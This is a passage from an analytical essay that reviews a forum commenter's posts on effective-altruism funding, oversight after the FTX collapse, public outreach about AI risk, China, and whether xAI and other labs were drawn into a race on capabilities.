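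The managers expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million, with Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz among the funders. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* invites anyone giving away at least $100,000 this year to join as a funder, so most small donors would still need a pooled fund.

Lightcone waived its usual 5% fee on the Long-Term Future Fund's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter welcomed this but thought the larger conflict lay in who would receive the grants, since in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. Beckstead had faced a similar problem in 2018, when both of his funds gave money to CEA while he was one of its trustees. Gaensbauer was not too worried about the trusteeship, which had been public since the funds began, but was concerned that CEA and 80,000 Hours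 had each received money from both funds. Gaensbauer did not consider even that a conflict of interest, because Beckstead earnestly believed the grants were for the best.

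## Posts and comments since 2021 on donors, accountability and public outreach

On 29 December 2021, three years after complaining that two funds barely spent their money, Gaensbauer posted a list of places where new money had appeared, *Increased Availability and Willingness for Deployment of Resources*, with help from Chris Leong. In one of its 13 entries, Benjamin Todd, who ran 80,000 Hours, calls for "mega-projects" that could spend up to $100 million a year, several times what Gaensbauer had thought the whole AI safety field could use in 2016.

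The EA Infrastructure Fund, formerly the EA Community Fund, expected to grant more than $5 million in 2021, over nine times what Beckstead had paid out when he emptied it in 2018. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given out about $19 million, up from $5.4 million the year before. Vitalik Buterin, founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, had donated $25 million to the Future of Life Institute. Some of the new money was open to people without a track record. Open Philanthropy had announced early-career funding, and the blogger Scott Alexander was overseeing $1.5 million in grants.

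Gaensbauer wanted the list to help people plan and did not argue for any particular use of the money. The list is less useful for planning because its entries measure different things. Anthropic's first $124 million was investment in a company, and the doubling of staff at the research group Rethink Priorities used money rather than supplying it. The list also gives no indication of how long any of the money would last. One entry covers Sam Bankman-Fried, described as the richest person under 30, and the EA fellowships that FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, was offering. FTX went bankrupt less than eleven months later.

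### Who was in charge

After the bankruptcy, debate in EA shifted from how to spend money towards who had been overseeing the people who controlled it. Gaensbauer contributed mostly quick takes. When someone asked why they weren't full posts, Gaensbauer replied on 18 January 2023 that the quick takes were thoughts for at least some people to notice, and that full posts would bring feedback and controversy Gaensbauer wasn't ready to deal with.

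In a quick take on 24 January 2023, Gaensbauer discussed an old complaint that CEA behaved like the government of EA. Gaensbauer thought CEA had been more like the police, and that Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy had been the de facto government from about 2014 to 2020. In Gaensbauer's view, this changed with FTX's rise and again with its fall, and EA now had no government and no backup plan.

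The comparison works fairly well for the years around 2018, when Open Philanthropy's staff recommended many of the largest grants and also ran the pooled funds. It works less well afterward. By late 2024 Good Ventures was giving away roughly $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendations, so if governing means controlling the money, EA had a government again. Gaensbauer was probably closer to the truth about authority, because after FTX a rich donor's support was much weaker evidence that a project, or the donor, was sound.

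Two other notes from that month were about boards. On 15 January Gaensbauer wrote that Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy held too many board seats, if he still held the ones he had mentioned in June 2022, when he said he was on four boards besides Open Philanthropy's. An obvious reason for concern, though Gaensbauer didn't give one, is that a board has to question an organization's managers and sometimes replace them. That takes time and independence, and someone who also leads a major funder may be short of both. But a funder with a board seat may also hear about trouble early.

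The next day Gaensbauer pointed out in a note that Beckstead, Toby Ord and William MacAskill had sat on CEA's small board for most of 2016 to 2020, the period of the longest run of mistakes that CEA acknowledges on its website. The first version of the note named Karnofsky instead of Ord. Gaensbauer had asked CEA to check it, and he published the correction with an apology.

Gaensbauer's broadest charge, made on 15 January, was that EA had not taken many whistleblowers seriously enough, and that listening to them might have prevented many of its problems or at least resolved them sooner. Gaensbauer cited as an example a 2019 review of problems in EA and existential-risk research by Simon Knutsson, who had worked in the field. Chana Messinger asked for something more concrete. She doubted that ignored whistleblowers were the reason so much had gone wrong, though she thought she might agree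 with a similar claim. Gaensbauer did not reply in the thread.

Messinger's doubt seems justified, at least about FTX. To show that listening would have prevented the losses, Gaensbauer needed to point to someone who knew about the fraud and warned people in EA. Knutsson's review was about other problems. Gaensbauer noted in an update to another comment that three former executives of FTX and its sister firm Alameda Research had pleaded guilty by July 2023. Insiders like these had strong reasons to keep quiet. Knutsson's complaints may still have deserved a better hearing.

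### Moskovitz and the EA Forum

With FTX gone, EA depended even more on Dustin Moskovitz. In a half-joking quick take of 14 June 2023, Gaensbauer considered whether Moskovitz should adopt a bolder public image and decided that it was too risky. He reasoned that because Moskovitz was a quiet donor with few enemies, the bankruptcy of his software company, Asana, would hurt EA far less than FTX's had. Gaensbauer is probably right about EA's reputation, but he leaves out the money. EA relies so heavily on Moskovitz's fortune that it would have a problem if the fortune shrank, however well people thought of him.

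By April 2025 Moskovitz had quit the EA Forum, and people were wondering whether Good Ventures would cut its support. In a quick take on 13 April, Gaensbauer argued that many of them might be overestimating the connection between his exit and lower funding, because other wealthy donors had almost always avoided the forum and still had stable relationships with EA organizations. Gaensbauer thought some link was likely, and suggested watching the size and type of grants that Open Philanthropy recommended for the rest of the year.

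Later AI safety grants support Gaensbauer's view. Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants more than tripled in 2025, and in 2026 Moskovitz was among the expected funders of Lightcone Commons. But Gaensbauer was asking about EA projects in general, and Good Ventures could spend more on technical research while cutting back elsewhere. It had already become more selective before the quick take. By late 2024 it had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy, so Open Philanthropy took such proposals to other donors. For an organization doing that kind of advocacy, Good Ventures' stated limits were more informative than whether Moskovitz had a forum account.

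### Talking to the public

People in EA sometimes use the term "weirdness points" for the limited amount of strangeness the public will tolerate before it stops listening. In an undated comment, Gaensbauer observed that this amount can grow, especially if some supporters of a strange cause become rich and give the cause tens of millions of dollars. A movement can still use up its points too fast and damage its reputation.

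In June 2022 Darren McKee, a policy analyst and podcaster, announced in *FYI* that he had written 30,000 words of a book for general readers about the threat from AI. He took seriously the risk that more public awareness could make things worse, but expected the effect to be neutral or good. Gaensbauer went further in a LessWrong comment, saying that past attempts to tell the public about existential risk from AI had clearly not been good enough. Failing to look for new ones was also a risk, Gaensbauer argued, because if only consequences matter, harm from staying silent counts as much as harm from speaking badly. Gaensbauer thought outreach should aim for the right kind of attention rather than simply more of it.

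The comment recommended some safeguards from MacAskill, including a rule for the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five people could each publish a book, and they estimate its effect on the world at −4, −2, −1, +1 and +5. If each acts alone, the most optimistic one publishes, although three of the five expect harm. Under the rule, they follow the median estimate, which is −1, so nobody publishes. If the estimates were −2, −1, +1, +2 and +5, the median would be +1 and the book would be published, although two people expect harm. The rule restrains the most optimistic person without giving the most cautious one a veto, which fits an argument that caution has downsides.

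Other commenters were less sure about outreach. One asked how reaching a general audience could do any good overall. McKee answered that some people would care if they knew more, and that their concern could interest people with power, who might then increase funding for AI safety or governance. Another commenter warned that extra research money might go to dead ends or dilute the valuable work, much as Turchin had feared in 2016. In *Seeking Input to AI Safety Book for non-technical audience*, McKee (2023) mentions a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund the year before, so the fund evidently thought the book was worth a try.

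Gaensbauer offered no evidence that earlier outreach had failed, but surveys give some idea of how aware the public was of AI risk. In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness, began asking people to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. It counted anyone who mentioned AI, robots or computers as aware. Rethink Priorities gives the group's earlier US figure as about 7%, and the Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the later one. With samples of about 300, the margins of error are roughly 3 and 5 percentage points, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the rise.

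It is harder to say what did raise awareness. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and AI was constantly in the news afterward, so awareness might have risen without any outreach. People can also know about a danger without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilization. They blame people's reluctance to think about death, people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth, and the messages' failure to relate to people's own lives. This is close to what Gaensbauer meant by the wrong kind of attention. Much of the concrete progress on severe AI risks, such as export controls on chips and companies' safety policies, has come from people working for years out of public view.

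Another undated comment was about a public debate in which Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI risk was serious, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against them. A reviewer suggested that Bengio might have done better alongside someone more extreme, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Gaensbauer, who had not yet watched the recording, disagreed, arguing that people with moderate positions can still use immoderate rhetoric. Gaensbauer expected Yudkowsky to come across as an extremist whatever he argued, and also found it maddening that LeCun and Mitchell had mostly used the worse arguments for their side.

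On 22 August 2023, Gaensbauer published the post *Public Cognitive Dissonance About Existential Risk Is Terrifying*. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's behavior. In June 2023, Elsey and Moss had polled Americans for Rethink Priorities and estimated that most adults did not actively worry about harm from AI. A lack of worry is dissonance only in people who also believe the danger is real. They may need a reason to think that acting would help, whereas people who have never thought of AI as a threat need information.

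### China

On 17 April 2023 Gaensbauer posted a collection of EA Forum comments by Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist and long-time participant in EA, with a short introduction of his own. The introduction divides AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, into a philosophical part about what human control would look like, a technical part, and a part about human values. Gaensbauer thought people underrated the part about values. Even if someone could align a powerful AI with human values, they would have to choose whose values, and somebody would control that choice.

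Miller thought there were compelling reasons to believe that alignment is impossible even in principle, because people, companies and countries want incompatible things. He also thought it could be dangerous to assume that alignment is solvable, since China might leave the problem to clever Americans and plan to copy their solution. He found it far from obvious that China would rush ahead if the United States slowed down, as Americans often say it would. He argued that, apart from aiming to retake Taiwan, China did not show the kind of expansionism that would make a military AI race necessary. He suspected that EA, whose members mostly live in Western democracies, neglected ideas that could work in China or Russia.

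Gaensbauer called these comments insightful, which doesn't mean he agreed with all of them. Miller wrote below the post that he was no China expert, though he had visited the country and taught online for a Chinese university, and invited corrections from people who knew more. The only other commenter pointed to work that researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had done with Chinese institutions, which is evidence that the field had not ignored China altogether. Gaensbauer returned to Chinese AI on 5 January 2025, when he posted a link to an article about Chinese researchers replicating an advanced OpenAI model.

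### xAI and the race between labs

When Elon Musk launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, Leong (2023) asked in *What does the launch of x.ai mean for AI Safety?* whether people who cared about safety should apply for jobs there. One hopeful sign was that the company's only listed adviser was Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher.

Gaensbauer replied on 25 July and was fairly pessimistic about xAI. Gaensbauer wrote that the other leading labs had all started out intending to avoid a race to build more capable AI. Each did some useful safety research in its first years, then joined a race in which its alignment work fell behind. Gaensbauer had seen many people say this of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and knew of no reason to expect better from xAI. Gaensbauer expected people to see the company as mildly good for safety at first, but thought the harm might visibly outweigh the benefit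 within a couple of years.

Musk's own record was the other reason for pessimism. Gaensbauer thought Musk had arguably done more than any other donor except perhaps Moskovitz to make AI safety what it was, through his early gift to the Future of Life Institute and his public advocacy. But many people now considered OpenAI, which might not have existed without Musk, the biggest failure in the history of AI safety.

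Later events supported the pessimistic forecast. In July 2025, two years on, xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, Musk's social network, after users used Grok to make sexualized images of real people.

It held up partly for a different reason from the one Gaensbauer gave. At xAI's launch, Musk said the company was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*), so it entered the race in its first week rather than being slowly drawn into it.

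OpenAI is a better example of the pattern. In July 2023 it promised 20% of its computing power to a new alignment team. *AISN #14*, an AI safety newsletter, called this the largest commitment to safety research by any leading lab or government, but noted that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton wanted labs to spend about half their resources on safety. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

It is still reasonable to think that labs founded with safety in mind do some good. Marks conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but said they at least tested their models beforehand and wrote up the results. This gave critics a standard to hold xAI to. These labs also let safety researchers work directly on the most advanced models, and Anthropic's success is the source of the large charitable pledges that nonprofits now hope to receive.

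Whether this outweighs the harm depends on what other companies would have done without Anthropic. If they would have moved just as fast, the world gained a more careful competitor with little harm. If Anthropic made them speed up, its safety research has to make up for the lost time, and nobody has a good way to measure how much time was lost. Gaensbauer's comment describes what happened to the labs but doesn't estimate what would have happened without them.
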